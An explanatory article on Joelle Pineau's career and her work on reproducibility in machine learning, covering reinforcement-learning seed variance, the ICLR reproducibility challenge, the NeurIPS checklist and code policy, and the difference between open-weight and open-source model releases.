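# Joelle Pineau on open science, reproducibility and open-weight AI releases

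## Who Joelle Pineau is, and what "reproducible" and "open" mean

Joelle Pineau is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor at McGill University in Montreal. Since August 2025 she has also been the chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses and governments. From 2017 to 2025 she worked for Meta, the parent company of Facebook, and by the end she headed its research laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR). For much of that time she has argued that machine learning researchers should publish their experiments in a form that other people can repeat. She has also argued that companies should release their AI models so that outsiders can run and change them. The field's leading conference adopted a programme for repeatable experiments in 2019, but whether companies should release their models is still in dispute.

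### From Waterloo to Cohere

Pineau earned her first degree in systems design engineering at the University of Waterloo. During a work term at a flight research laboratory in Ottawa, she helped build a speech recogniser for helicopter cockpits. She asked her manager whether a woman could test it, since men's and women's voices differ in range. He could not find a female pilot, so he put Pineau in the second seat and had her fly the helicopter and run the test protocol. She told the story in early 2026 on *Pioneers of AI*, a podcast on the Masters of Scale site, and added that one subject was too few for a thorough evaluation but enough for a rough check on the gap.

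Pineau finished her doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004. It dealt with planning under uncertainty, which is how a machine should choose a series of actions when it cannot see everything relevant. For example, a robot that fetches things for a patient may mishear a request. It can assign a probability to each thing the patient might want and revise the probabilities after every new sound or movement. It then picks the action with the best outcome on average, which may well be to ask again. Working out the best action for every possible set of probabilities takes far too long for all but tiny problems. Pineau's method, point-based value iteration, does the calculation for only a sample of those sets. In *Joëlle Pineau*, its 2026 biography of her as an honorary graduate, the University of Ottawa credits her with pioneering algorithms for problems of this kind.

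She co-directs the Reasoning and Learning Lab at McGill and is a core member of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. She kept her university post when she went into industry. In September 2017 Yann LeCun, a founder of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), announced in *Expanding Facebook AI Research to Montreal* (LeCun, 2017) that she would lead a new laboratory there. It would add to FAIR's more than 100 scientists in Menlo Park, New York and Paris, and would specialise in dialogue systems and in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A month later, in *A conversation with Dr. Joëlle Pineau*, Pineau (2017) gave FAIR's openness as one of her reasons for joining. She said that some companies shared a little of their research and some shared none, whereas FAIR was "an extreme model", and that she could spend half her time in academia because FAIR published papers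 and code.

Her title at the company changed at least twice after that. By February 2021 she was co-managing director of FAIR and oversaw its laboratories in Montreal, Seattle, Pittsburgh and Menlo Park, according to the biography printed with her New York University talk, *Building reproducible reusable and robust deep reinforcement learning systems* (2021). The other co-managing director, Antoine Bordes, held the title for his last three years at Meta, according to the Prairie Institute, a Paris research centre. That puts his start at about 2020, but Pineau's start date is less certain. In June 2022 Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, moved FAIR into the division that works on virtual reality. In his announcement, *Building with AI across all of Meta* (2022), he named Pineau, Bordes and LeCun as FAIR's leaders and put Pineau in charge of a new group to review progress in AI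 across the company.

Bordes had left by March 2023, when the European defence company Helsing announced that he had joined it (Helsing, 2023). Pineau led all of FAIR from early 2023, according to a Bloomberg report that the South China Morning Post ran as *Meta’s AI research chief to exit, jolting US$65 billion investment drive*. She was a vice-president and, by the time she left, reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox. She announced her departure on 1 April 2025, and Reuters gave her last day as 30 May. Cohere hired her that August.

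Short biographies confuse these posts. The heading of Mila's *Joelle Pineau* page still lists her as co-managing director at Meta, while the text below it places her at Cohere. Pineau told the podcast that the FAIR team she was leading grew from about 100 people to about 600. The lower figure fits FAIR as a whole in 2017, when she ran only the new Montreal laboratory, so the growth took place over her eight years at Meta, not just the two or so when she led FAIR alone. The dates also matter for judging who was responsible for Meta's model releases. She shared the management of FAIR when Meta released its first large language models in 2022, and had only just taken sole charge when it released the first Llama models in 2023.

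### Four ways for a result to hold up

People use "reproducible" loosely, often as a synonym for "replicable". *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports on the programme Pineau helped run at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. It separates four terms by whether a repeat of a study uses the same data and whether it uses the same analysis.

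| | Same analysis | Different analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Same data** | Reproducible | Robust |
| **Different data** | Replicable | Generalisable |

"Analysis" here covers the code and other tools that turn data into a result. Suppose, for example, that a team trains a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The team has 10,000 X-rays from one hospital, sets aside 1,000 for testing, and reports that the program labels 90 per cent of the test X-rays correctly.

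The result is reproducible if another team using the same films, the same split between training and test, and the same code also gets about 90 per cent. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same code can produce slightly different programs unless the team also publishes its random starting point. Pineau and colleagues ask for similar rather than identical results, but do not specify how similar they must be. They assume that a small change, such as using a different computer, makes no real difference.

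The result is replicable if the new team runs the same code on new films, such as those the hospital took the following year, and the accuracy holds. It is robust if the team writes its own program from the description in the paper, runs it on the original films, and the accuracy holds. It is generalisable if the team writes its own program, uses films from another hospital and still reaches the same conclusion.

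Suppose the original hospital X-rayed its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a distinctive mark in the corner of the film. A program could score well by finding the mark and ignoring the lungs. The other team would reproduce the 90 per cent. The next year's films would carry the same marks, so the result would replicate too. A newly written program would probably find the same shortcut, so the result would look robust. The score would fall only at a hospital that used one machine for everybody.

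Reproducibility, on which Pineau and colleagues concentrated, is therefore the least demanding of the four. From a reproducible result a reader learns that the researchers got the number they reported by the means they described; the number may still not mean what they think it means. Pineau did not claim otherwise. In her 2018 NeurIPS lecture, *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, she quoted a definition from a report for the US National Science Foundation, whose writers called reproducibility "a minimum necessary condition for a finding to be believable and informative". (The lecture grouped its material under reproducibility, reusability and robustness, so even her own vocabulary shifted a little between 2018 and 2020.)

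Some researchers objected to sharing code because a team that reruns faulty code will repeat the fault, and would learn more by writing the program from scratch. Pineau and colleagues accepted this point and classed it as a matter of robustness. But they argued that code still greatly helps anyone who wants to check a method or rewrite it, much as it is easier to check a mathematical proof than to find one.

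### What there is to share

Open science is the wider practice of making papers, code, data and other research materials permanently available to anyone. Pineau and colleagues treated it as a way to make results more reproducible, and built their programme to encourage it. But Pineau distinguished the two. "No one is demanding that a company release all its proprietary code and data," she wrote in a December 2019 post on the company's AI site, *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility*. She suggested that a company could publish anonymised or artificial data, or part of its code, which others could read but not run. Strictly, nobody can reproduce a result from code that does not run, but such code would help a team that wanted to write its own version, which is the test for robustness.

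A language model has more parts to share than the X-ray classifier does. It is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it, and by repeating this it can write an answer or computer code. To train one, engineers collect a very large body of text (the training data) and write software (the training code) that has the model predict that text and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch of predictions. The final numbers are the weights. Large models have many billions of them, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. A much shorter program, the inference code, loads the weights and produces answers.

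The developers may also publish a paper on what they did and a training log, which is the running record of settings, crashes, restarts and changes of plan. Papers tend to leave these details out, though other engineers may need them most. The licence sets the legal terms on which other people may use any of this. It can forbid commercial use, forbid particular uses, or allow any use.

Developers can hand out these pieces in many combinations. The main degrees of access run roughly as follows.

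| Form of access | What outsiders get | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Answers from a model on the developer's computers | Put questions to the model, within limits that the developer sets and can change |
| Gated release | The weights, for applicants whom the developer approves, usually researchers under a non-commercial licence | Run the model on their own machines, study its insides and retrain it, within the licence |
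| Open-weight release | The weights, for anyone to download, usually with inference code | The same, without applying |
| Full release | Weights, inference code, training code, training data and documentation | All of that, and repeat the training from the start |

The largest difference is between the hosted service and everything below it. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, correct a fault for all users at once, or switch the model off. Once it has given out the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and a gated release stays restricted only as long as every approved recipient keeps the file private.

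People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports until it drafts them well. Somebody else might use the same technique to make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, but they can inspect the data and the result. Running a model locally does not make it open. Cohere, for example, sells its software privately and installs it on customers' own machines so that their data stays on site.

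### Open source and open weight

In the *Pioneers of AI* interview, Pineau distinguished "open source" from "open weight", two terms that companies and journalists often confuse. She started from her years in academic computer science, where it is standard to share the code, the data and the paper. She uses "open source" to mean sharing all the information that went into a piece of research, in a way that helps others reproduce the result. People can download an open-weight model's weights, run the network locally, fine-tune it and adapt it, but they may have only the inference code, without the training code or training data.

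The strict sense is far from universal. When Pineau announced that she was leaving Meta, an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025), used "open-source" for Meta's practice of releasing "core components" of Llama for others to use or modify. Under Pineau's later definition, such a release would be open weight unless it also included the training code and data.

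The difference determines which claims an outsider can check. Suppose a company reports that its model scored 80 per cent on a mathematics test. Anyone with the weights, the inference code and the test can rerun it to check the score. A customer using a hosted version can try too, but only until the company changes the model. If the company also credits the score to a new training method, or says it kept the test questions out of the training data, outsiders cannot confirm either claim from the weights alone.

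Even after a full release, few people may be able to repeat the work. Pineau and colleagues faced this objection in 2019, when researchers complained that some experiments needed more computing than any reviewer could get. They replied that other teams had reproduced both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and BERT, an early language model, within months of their release. That reply is less convincing now. In 2026 Pineau told the podcast that industry now works "on a very different level" from universities in computing, data and team size. The weights are the part of a large model that most outsiders can use.

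People can also use released models for purposes other than checking results. Someone who downloads the X-ray classifier can do little with it except read X-rays, but a capable language model is a general tool that people can use in ways its makers never tested. Pineau's case for releasing models has therefore come to include a safety argument that it is better to release early and learn, because developers find some dangers only when many people use a system. That may be right, but it differs from her claim about experiments and needs different evidence. Does a norm that scientists adopted for checking one another's results also justify giving powerful models to anyone who wants them?

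## Reinforcement-learning results that could not be repeated, 2017–2018

Pineau's argument about experiments grew out of problems in her own field, reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a rule called its policy, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a whole attempt. In one common exercise, the agent controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged figure that earns reward by running forward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. For HalfCheetah, the network takes in the positions of the joints and outputs the forces to apply to them. Policy-gradient methods estimate how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the expected total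 reward, then shift the weights in the direction that raises it.

A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data as it trains, unlike an X-ray classifier, which learns from a fixed set of films. Early luck can therefore change what the agent experiences for the rest of its training. Like any neural network, the agent starts from a random point, but chance also enters through the actions it tries and sometimes through the simulator. A single number, the random seed, sets the sequence of random choices. Researchers usually train the same agent several times with different seeds and average the scores.

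### One algorithm against itself

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam, Pineau and three colleagues asked how far anyone could trust such averages. They tested four policy-gradient algorithms that other researchers used as baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat: Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG) and the actor-critic method ACKTR. The tasks came from the physics simulator MuJoCo and included HalfCheetah, a two-legged walker, a swimmer and Hopper, a one-legged figure that falls over easily. For most comparisons, the team ran each setting with five seeds and changed one thing at a time.

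In the simplest test, they ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, as if comparing two methods. The two learning curves were far apart. A t-test, which estimates how likely a gap that large would be if the groups did not really differ, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Both groups had run the same program, but most readers would accept that result as a real difference. Pineau gave a similar example in a December 2017 talk. According to conference notes by Abel, who attended, either of two methods could beat the other on the same task, depending on the seed.

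One division of ten runs shows that this can happen, but not how often. For a rough idea of the frequency, suppose two algorithms are identical, each with a true mean score of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500 between runs, and the scores follow a bell curve. A researcher runs each algorithm five times. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 500 × √(2/5), or about 316. A gap of 600 or more in either direction, which would look like a 30 per cent improvement for the higher-scoring algorithm, arises by chance in about 6 per cent of comparisons. If 100 teams each tested a new method that was no better than the old one, about three would see the new method win by that much. Those three would also find it easiest to publish because, as Pineau and colleagues pointed out, the field is biased towards positive results.

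Selecting which runs to report distorts the results more. In the same invented example, the best of five runs is on average about 580 points above the true mean, so a team that compares its best run with the baseline's average can expect to show a gain of nearly 30 per cent even if its method is no better. Reporting only the top three of ten runs raises the average by about 530 points and also makes the results look more consistent, because the bad runs are left out. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind seven well-known papers. Two reported only their top runs, and the other five used between three and nine.

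### Settings, rewards and code

Seeds are random, but many of the other differences came from choices that papers often left out. These included hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the size of the network. PPO averaged 2,790 on Hopper with two layers of 64 units, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units, a design that other researchers commonly used. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered PPO's average from 2,201 to −1,180 and raised DDPG's from 4,198 to 5,579. Even changing the activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input, raised TRPO's average on HalfCheetah from 1,939 to 3,041.

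PPO may still be able to use a large network, despite its collapse. The team found that each training update changed the policy about 33 times as much with the bigger network, so other settings, such as the learning rate, probably needed adjusting to match. That takes work, and researchers have little reason to do it for a rival's method. A team that tunes its own method for weeks and leaves the baseline on default settings can get better results without having a better method. In her December 2018 lecture at NeurIPS, Pineau asked how motivated researchers are to find the best hyperparameters for their baselines.

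The size of the reward also mattered. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the numbers the network has to learn. People who used DDPG often multiplied rewards by 0.1. On HalfCheetah, Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. The effect depended on the task and on whether the network included a step that rescales its internal numbers, so the researchers could not recommend a single multiplier.

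They also ran three published versions of TRPO with the same network design. The table gives the average score and its standard error over five runs.

| TRPO code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, 2015 | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab, 2016 | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines, 2017 | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

One known cause of the gap is that the rllab version estimated future reward with a linear formula, while the others used a neural network. Someone who saw only "TRPO" in a table of results would not know about this difference, and a researcher could make a new method look good on HalfCheetah just by comparing it with the Baselines code.

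Which method won also depended on the task. DDPG scored 5,037 on HalfCheetah to PPO's 3,043, but only 1,632 on Hopper to PPO's 2,715. In the network tests, PPO had scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah, also on default settings, and the paper does not explain the difference. On the walker, ACKTR averaged 44 per cent more than DDPG, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain ran from −81 to +112 per cent. An agent could also fail at its task and still get a respectable score. The swimmer could collect about 130 points by curling up and flailing, so Henderson and colleagues advised researchers to show videos of what an agent had learned as well as its score.

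Henderson and colleagues mostly used five runs for each result, so any single number may be off for the reasons they describe. They also studied only one family of algorithms on a few simulated bodies. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain large effects such as a drop from 2,790 to 61, with standard errors of 62 and 33. Henderson and colleagues declined to name a correct number of runs, but they asked for many runs with different seeds and for significance tests. They said the most important step was to report every hyperparameter, implementation detail and evaluation method, for the baselines as well as the new method.

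### Was it only reinforcement learning?

Pineau connected these results to a wider concern about reproducibility in science. In her 2018 lecture and the 2020 paper, she cited a 2016 survey by the journal *Nature* in which more than 70 per cent of researchers had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment and more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. Packt, a technology publisher that wrote up the lecture, added that 52 per cent of the 1,576 respondents saw a significant reproducibility crisis and 38 per cent a slight one. The survey does not estimate the share of experiments that cannot be reproduced, and it covers all of science, so it is weak evidence about machine learning.

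Edward Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) came closer to measuring how often results could be reproduced. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff had tried to implement the methods in 255 papers, dating from 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75 per cent of its claims. He succeeded with 162 papers (63.5 per cent). In the vocabulary Pineau and colleagues later adopted, he was testing robustness rather than reproducibility.

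Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85 per cent) and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not (4 per cent). Pineau and colleagues called the contrast striking but warned of a selection effect, since authors who knew that their results held up may have been readier to answer. They added that large replication projects in other disciplines had not seen a similar improvement when the original authors took part. Raff suggested that a reply may also have given him more motivation to keep trying.

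The 50 papers were probably unusual, since Raff often wrote to authors because something in a paper was unclear or missing. He reproduced 23 of them (46 per cent), compared with 139 (68 per cent) of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact. The 4 per cent figure therefore describes a small group of papers that may already have been giving him trouble, and is not a general success rate for working without the authors' help.

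Other parts of Raff's study fit Pineau's emphasis on reporting. He reproduced 72 per cent of papers that specified their hyperparameters and 38 per cent of those that did not. Releasing code made no statistically significant difference, but Raff had avoided looking at released code, so this result is weak evidence about how useful code is to someone who reads it. He reproduced none of the ten papers that needed a computing cluster. He reproduced 27 of 28 deep-learning papers, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that neural networks cause the problem. But he was the only person attempting the reproductions, he chose papers that interested him, and his list of topics has no heading for reinforcement learning. He rarely suspected that a result was false. Pineau and her colleagues likewise left open whether machine learning had a reproduction problem like that of other sciences or a reporting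 problem.

### Students as inspectors

In October 2017, a few weeks after the reinforcement-learning paper appeared, Pineau and three co-organisers invited people to pick a paper submitted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and try to repeat its experiments. ICLR was suitable because it posts all its submissions publicly during review, and because the timing matched the autumn term. University teachers could set the work as the final project in a graduate course, according to the organisers' page, McGill University's *ICLR 2018 Reproducibility Challenge*.

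Each participant was to act as an "inspector" of the experiments. They could use the authors' code or write their own, and they could choose to repeat only part of a paper. A student without enough computing power for the new method might check just the simple baseline, which authors sometimes implemented carelessly. The organisers asked which parts of a paper a team could reproduce, and how much computing, time and correspondence with the authors this took, rather than asking for a verdict of pass or fail. Google provided cloud credits of about $50 per student, with more on request.

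In Pineau's own course at McGill University, students did the assignment *Reproducible Machine Learning* in groups of three. A written report of up to eight pages counted for 70 per cent of the project mark, a three-minute presentation for 10 per cent, and a one-page summary for 20 per cent. Each group had to post its summary publicly beside the paper, where its authors could reply. Authors therefore got an outside check before the conference made its decisions, from students who earned credit for work that professional researchers had little incentive to do.

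Participants from 31 institutions claimed 123 papers. Packt reported that 80 per cent of authors changed their papers after the feedback, but did not say how many authors there were or how large the changes were. The figure shows at most that many authors found the comments useful, and does not measure how many papers' results could be reproduced.

The organisers ran the challenge again for ICLR 2019 and asked teams to check a public list to avoid duplicating one another's work. This time participants claimed 90 papers, according to Pineau and Sinha (2019), in *Machine Learning Reproducibility*. In May 2019 Nicolas Rougier, editor of *ReScience C*, announced that the journal had published a selection of the participants' reports, which meant that a student could now get a publication from repeating somebody else's experiment.

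### What Pineau asked for in 2018

Pineau took the findings to the field's main conferences, speaking at ICLR in the spring and giving a lecture at NeurIPS in December. In her ICLR abstract, she said she would report on the first challenge. For the NeurIPS lecture, her team surveyed 50 reinforcement-learning papers from that year's leading conferences. Ninety per cent gave all the hyperparameters for the method they proposed, but only 60 per cent did so for the baselines. Fifty-five per cent linked to code, 20 per cent explained how the hyperparameters were chosen, and 5 per cent (two or three papers) used a significance test.

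Many researchers drew a shaded band around the learning curves in their papers to suggest uncertainty, without saying whether it showed a standard deviation, a confidence interval or something else. "Shading is good but shading is not knowledge unless you define it properly," Pineau said, in Packt's account. She proposed a checklist on which authors would state such details, including the exact number of runs, the range of hyperparameters tried and any data excluded. This was the first draft of the checklist that NeurIPS adopted the next year.

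Pineau also proposed testing agents in conditions they had not seen in training. In most machine learning it is a basic error to test a program on the examples it trained on, but reinforcement-learning researchers routinely trained and tested an agent in the same simulator. Pineau called many of these simulators "ridiculously simple" and easy to memorise. Better reporting would not have exposed this problem, because a fully described test can still be too easy. She suggested that researchers at least use separate seeds for training and testing, and showed a more demanding test in which her team had replaced the black background of the Atari game Breakout with video of real scenes. The team used different videos for training and testing, so an agent that had memorised the screen instead of learning to follow the ball would fail.

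Packt reported that Pineau disagreed with people who took results like hers to mean that the whole field was broken. Methods differ in how many hyperparameters they have and how much those hyperparameters affect their performance. The best choice often depends on how much data and computing power a user has, so a fair comparison may have no clear winner.

### How many runs are enough?

Henderson and colleagues did not settle how many runs an experiment needs. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer showed how to calculate this number from the risk of error a researcher will accept. They also warned that the usual tests can misstate that risk when the scores violate the tests' assumptions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), whose authors thanked Pineau for discussions, put a confidence interval around the interquartile mean,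 the average of the middle half of the scores. This has become one of the most popular ways to report results.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and a newer algorithm, SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated tasks for *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In about two-thirds of cases the scores departed clearly from a bell curve, so calculations like those in the invented example above are only approximate. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30 per cent of PPO runs failed outright while the rest did well. The failed runs all scored outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean. At that failure rate, a set of five runs would include no failures about one time in six.

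Tanaka and Mahmood also object that researchers confuse two kinds of error bar. A confidence interval describes how well researchers know the average, so it shrinks as they add runs, however erratic the algorithm is. Someone who wants to use the algorithm on a real robot needs to know how bad a single run might be. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and plotting individual runs at those points.

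The same difficulty now affects language models, which developers often train further with reinforcement learning after the main training on text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the standard calculation for this setting. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a team needs about 16 × (σ/Δ)² runs of each version, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gain. With the measured deviation of about 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs, and a gain of 3 points takes 44. A gain of 2 points, typical of many published results, takes about 99, which is more than almost any team runs. In the invented example, a true gain of 200 points would also need about 99 runs, compared with the five that were customary in 2017.

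Tanaka and Mahmood describe large numbers of independent runs as still the best practice in 2026, but they note that this takes so much computing that many researchers cannot get sound evidence from large experiments.

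## The NeurIPS checklist, code policy and reproducibility challenge, 2019 onward

Pineau presented her draft checklist at NeurIPS in December 2018. In January 2019 the organisers tried it on authors sending in the final versions of their 2018 papers, and used the feedback to reword some questions and cut repetition. In May, researchers had to fill it in to submit a paper to the 2019 conference. For that conference the organisers also adopted a policy on sharing code and ran a new round of the reproducibility challenge that Pineau had started at ICLR. Pineau and colleagues reported on all three the next year.

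### Seventeen items

The idea for the checklist came from aviation and medicine. Boeing introduced pre-flight checklists in 1935, after one of its prototypes crashed, and surgical teams now use them to prevent oversights. The closest model for the NeurIPS version was a form that the journal *Nature* requires from authors in the life sciences. Pineau and colleagues also cited evidence that CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials, had made those reports more complete. The NeurIPS checklist was less binding than a pre-flight one, because an author could answer "no" to an item and still submit the paper.

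The 2019 version had 17 items. Authors marked each one "yes", "no" or "not applicable", with room for a comment, when they submitted the paper in May and again with the final version in October. Three items dealt with the model or algorithm: a clear description of it, an analysis of how much time, memory and data it needs, and a link to downloadable code with a list of the other software required. Three dealt with theory: a statement of each result, an explanation of its assumptions, and a complete proof. The remaining eleven covered data and experimental results.

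Suppose the team that built the pneumonia classifier fills in the form. It has proved no theorems, so it marks the three theory items "not applicable". Its other answers might look like this.

| Item | Answer | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code, with all dependencies | Yes | Training and test code, with the version of each library |
| How the data were collected, and how many | Yes | 10,000 chest X-rays from one hospital |
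| Link to the data | No | Patient privacy |
| Excluded data and pre-processing | Yes | Removed blurred films first; shrank the rest to one size |
| Split between training, validation and test | Yes | At random: 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Hyperparameters: range tried, how chosen, final values | Yes | Tried five learning rates; kept the most accurate on the validation films |
| Exact number of runs | Yes | Five, with different seeds |
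| Definition of the measure | Yes | Share of test films labelled correctly |
| Error bars; average and variation | Yes | Mean 90%; bars show one standard deviation |
| Computing infrastructure | Yes | One graphics processor, six hours per run |

A reader can tell from these answers that 90 per cent is the average of five runs, not the best, and what the error bars mean. The form had no separate item for baselines, although Pineau's 2018 survey had found that authors reported much less about the baselines' settings than about those of their own methods. Every answer in the table could also be true of a classifier that had learned to rely on the portable machine's mark and ignore the lungs.

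### "Expected but not enforced"

The code policy was milder than the checklist. It applied to papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, and under its second clause code was "expected but not enforced". Only authors with accepted papers were expected to submit code, and they had until the deadline for final versions, 27 October 2019. They could submit a rewritten version of the code they had run, in which case anyone testing it would not, strictly, be checking the code that produced the published numbers. They could also submit code that would not run because it needed private data, unusual hardware or paid software, as long as they explained what was missing.

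Some researchers still objected because they worked with confidential data, such as medical or financial records. Pineau and colleagues suggested that they add results on a public dataset. Outsiders could then check the method, but would still have to take the researchers' word for the results on confidential data.

Researchers in industry said that their code contained intellectual property or depended on proprietary libraries. The organisers responded with conference figures showing that authors from companies often withheld their code at first, but most reported providing it by the final deadline. Their papers also had a higher acceptance rate than papers from universities. The voluntary policy evidently did companies no harm, but it also left them free not to disclose valuable work.

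Other researchers objected to the cost of computing, and the organisers replied that outside teams had already rebuilt AlphaGo and BERT. For AlphaGo, they cited an open re-implementation of AlphaZero, a successor. It is reassuring that a second well-equipped team can repeat a huge experiment, but this does not help a reviewer who has only a laptop and limited time. The remaining objection, described earlier, was that shared code spreads its authors' mistakes.

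The table shows how many papers came with code at NeurIPS under this policy, at NeurIPS the year before, and at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the field's second-largest conference.

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
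| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected from accepted papers, not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The rise in the share of NeurIPS papers with code, from under 50 per cent to 74.4 per cent in a year, is the programme's most visible result, and NeurIPS achieved it without penalising anyone. It is unclear how much of the rise the policy caused, because ICML worded its policy differently and reached 67 per cent in the same year, so the whole field may have been moving towards sharing code. The percentages also include code that nobody had tried to run.

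Reviewers used the code more than the organisers had expected. Of the 5,298 reviews in which reviewers said that code was provided, they had looked at it in 2,255 (43 per cent) and found it useful in 1,315 (25 per cent). In another 3,881 reviews, they had no code but wished they had. Papers submitted with code also tended to get higher scores.

### The challenge moves to accepted papers

The challenge opened on 31 October 2019, four days after the deadline for final versions. Participants chose from papers the conference had already accepted, whereas at ICLR they had examined papers still under review. They could use any code the authors had released and write to the authors by name, but their findings came too late to affect acceptance decisions.

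Participants from 73 institutions (63 universities and ten industrial laboratories) claimed 173 papers, about an eighth of the roughly 1,420 accepted and up from 90 at ICLR 2019. Reviewers then assessed 84 reports, and the journal *ReScience C* published a small selection. Pineau and colleagues gave no overall success rate because they found that most of the studies could not be reduced to a single score. A team might, for example, confirm one claim in a paper but not another. Participants also chose the papers themselves, so a success rate would not have shown what share of NeurIPS papers could be reproduced.

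### Did the papers get better?

Authors mostly answered "yes" to the checklist questions. They said that 97 per cent of submissions clearly described the model or algorithm, and that 87 per cent clearly defined the measure or statistics used to report results. But they marked error bars "not applicable" for 36 per cent of submissions. Theory papers explain only part of this, since just 9 per cent of submissions were mainly about theory. The remainder, about a quarter of all submissions, were mainly about other subjects, and their authors still considered error bars inapplicable less than two years after Henderson and colleagues had shown how much chance could change a result.

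When the organisers asked reviewers whether the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper, 34 per cent said yes. Those reviewers also gave higher scores, and the papers they found the answers useful for were more likely to be accepted. For many checklist items, papers with a "yes" answer were also accepted more often.

The checklist may have improved the papers, but other explanations fit the link with acceptance equally well. A careful team is likely to run enough experiments, define its error bars and write clearly with or without a checklist. Some topics may be both easier to document and more popular with reviewers. A reviewer who already likes a paper may also be more willing to call its checklist useful. Pineau and colleagues warned that differences in topic and in reviewers' expectations might account for the link.

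Acceptance is a poor measure of a paper's quality. In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate groups of reviewers, and one group rejected 57 per cent of the papers that the other accepted. NeurIPS could have tested the checklist with a similar experiment, by giving it to a random half of authors and having people who did not know who had received it judge the finished papers. Instead every author filled it in, so there was no comparison group.

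Pineau and colleagues acknowledged that they had no "concluding evidence" that the programme had improved papers. Their open questions included how the checklist affected authors, how accurately authors filled it in, and how it affected the finished paper. One of the encouraging signs they reported was a rise of nearly 40 per cent in submissions. But Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that submissions had been growing at roughly that rate for five years. The programme evidently did not put authors off, but the increase does not show that it improved their papers.

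The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language. Its main conferences adopted a checklist in 2020, and 11 of its 19 items matched items on Pineau's. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 sets of answers from four conferences. They compared the answers for accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Authors claimed to report eight of the ten items compared more often than the 2018 papers had. This may well reflect a real improvement, but it compares authors' own answers with an independent check, and authors probably overstate what they report. The rates hardly changed from one conference to the next, so any effect of the checklist seems to have come quickly.

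### One form for everything

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require each paper to include a statement on the research's wider effects, good and bad. The following year the programme chairs merged this statement and Pineau's checklist into a single paper checklist. They put it in the paper template so that authors would see the questions early. Beygelzimer and colleagues told authors that answering "yes" was generally better than answering "no", but that "no" was sometimes fine and not a reason for rejection. They told reviewers to reward authors for being open about a paper's limitations.

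By 2024 the form had 15 questions, six of which covered the same topics as the original 17 items. Authors now said in a single answer whether they had given all the training and test details, including how they split the data and chose the hyperparameters. The other nine questions dealt with topics such as ethics, licences and human participants in experiments. One of them marks a change in attitude to openness. The 2019 items on code and data had all encouraged release, but authors now also had to say whether they described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and the first example given was pretrained language models.

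The organisers have also tightened the rules since 2021, when authors could choose whether to explain their answers and whether to print the checklist with the final paper. According to the template reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), authors must now do both, and the conference rejects without review any paper that lacks the checklist. They can still answer "No" if they give a reason, such as the template's example that error bars would take too much computation.

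### Are the answers true?

The first evidence on the accuracy of checklist answers came from the 2019 conference. At least one reviewer confirmed that code was included for 71.5 per cent of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. The remaining 28.5 per cent is not a measure of dishonesty, because some reviewers may have overlooked a link. Magnusson and colleagues pointed out that counting only confirmed cases lowers the share of submissions with code from 38.8 to 27.7 per cent.

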